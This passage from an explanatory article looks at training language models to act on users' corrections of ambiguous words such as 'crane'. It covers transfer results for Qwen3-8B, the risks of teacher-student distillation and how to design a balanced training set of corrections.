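In other contexts, training on users' corrections could push a model too far towards the corrected sense. If users who meant the machine by "crane" leave satisfied without another message, the only follow-ups available for training favour the bird, even where the machine was the better guess. Developers would need to account for users who didn't object before they let such messages change the model's first reading.

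### From numbers to word senses

None of these methods has a published test on corrections of word sense. The nearest evidence is how well training on one kind of task carries over to others. Lin and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B only on mathematics conversations and then tested it on five other kinds of split task:

| Task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Function calls | 58.0 | 83.7 |
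| Code | 33.2 | 49.4 |
| Database queries | 54.3 | 70.0 |
| Describing tables | 23.8 | 29.4 |
| Summaries | 13.6 | 14.4 |

The first three rows are percentages of correct answers, and the last two are quality scores out of 100. The gains are large on tasks with right or wrong answers and much smaller for ordinary prose, which is what most people get when they ask about cranes. The difference for summaries is small enough to be due to chance.

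In the other direction, training on conversations built from factual questions, with no mathematics, also raised the model's accuracy on split mathematics problems from 65.9 to 76.7 percent. So the model seems to learn something general about answering at the end of a conversation. The training in *Found in Conversation* transferred less readily. Its models received 45 to 201 extra examples of each new kind of task before they were tested on function calls and database queries.

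The clean request has to specify the bird, because a teacher that reads only "How much does a crane weigh?" may answer about the machine and pass that preference on to the student. The number of onion bags doesn't raise this problem, because the teacher has no strong tendency to answer for four bags when the request says two.

Even that may not be enough. In Sedova and colleagues' experiments, Mixtral answered that Boeing was not a person even though the question had called it one. A teacher model that made this error would reinforce it. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't correct the teacher's own mistakes.

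Developers can leave out cases the teacher gets wrong, as Intent-OPSD does, but this limits what the student can learn. In the invented test of 100 words, the anchoring model failed on only 2 words when the request was clear from the start, so at least 18 of its 20 failures after corrections could be used for training. The frequency model failed on 18 words even with a clear request, so as few as 2 of its 20 failures might remain. Training would focus on errors caused by the earlier answer and leave out the words whose dominant sense was hardest to override.

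One possible remedy is to give the teacher a request without the ambiguous word, such as "How much does *Grus grus* weigh?" The frequency model answered questions of this kind correctly, so training it on those answers could teach it to give the same facts when the user says "crane" and means the bird. Nobody seems to have tried this. The method wouldn't help a model that has learned nothing about the bird under any name.

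The training set would also need corrections in both directions. If every conversation moved from the dominant sense to a rarer one, the student might learn to choose the rarer sense whenever a user objected. Some examples would therefore need users who write "I mean the machine" after an answer about the bird, and others would need users who make false claims that the model should resist. To reduce relapse, the set would also need later questions such as "How tall are they?", each paired with a clean request that still names the bird. A fair test would use words that never appeared in training, because a model could learn that cranes are often birds without learning to follow corrections.
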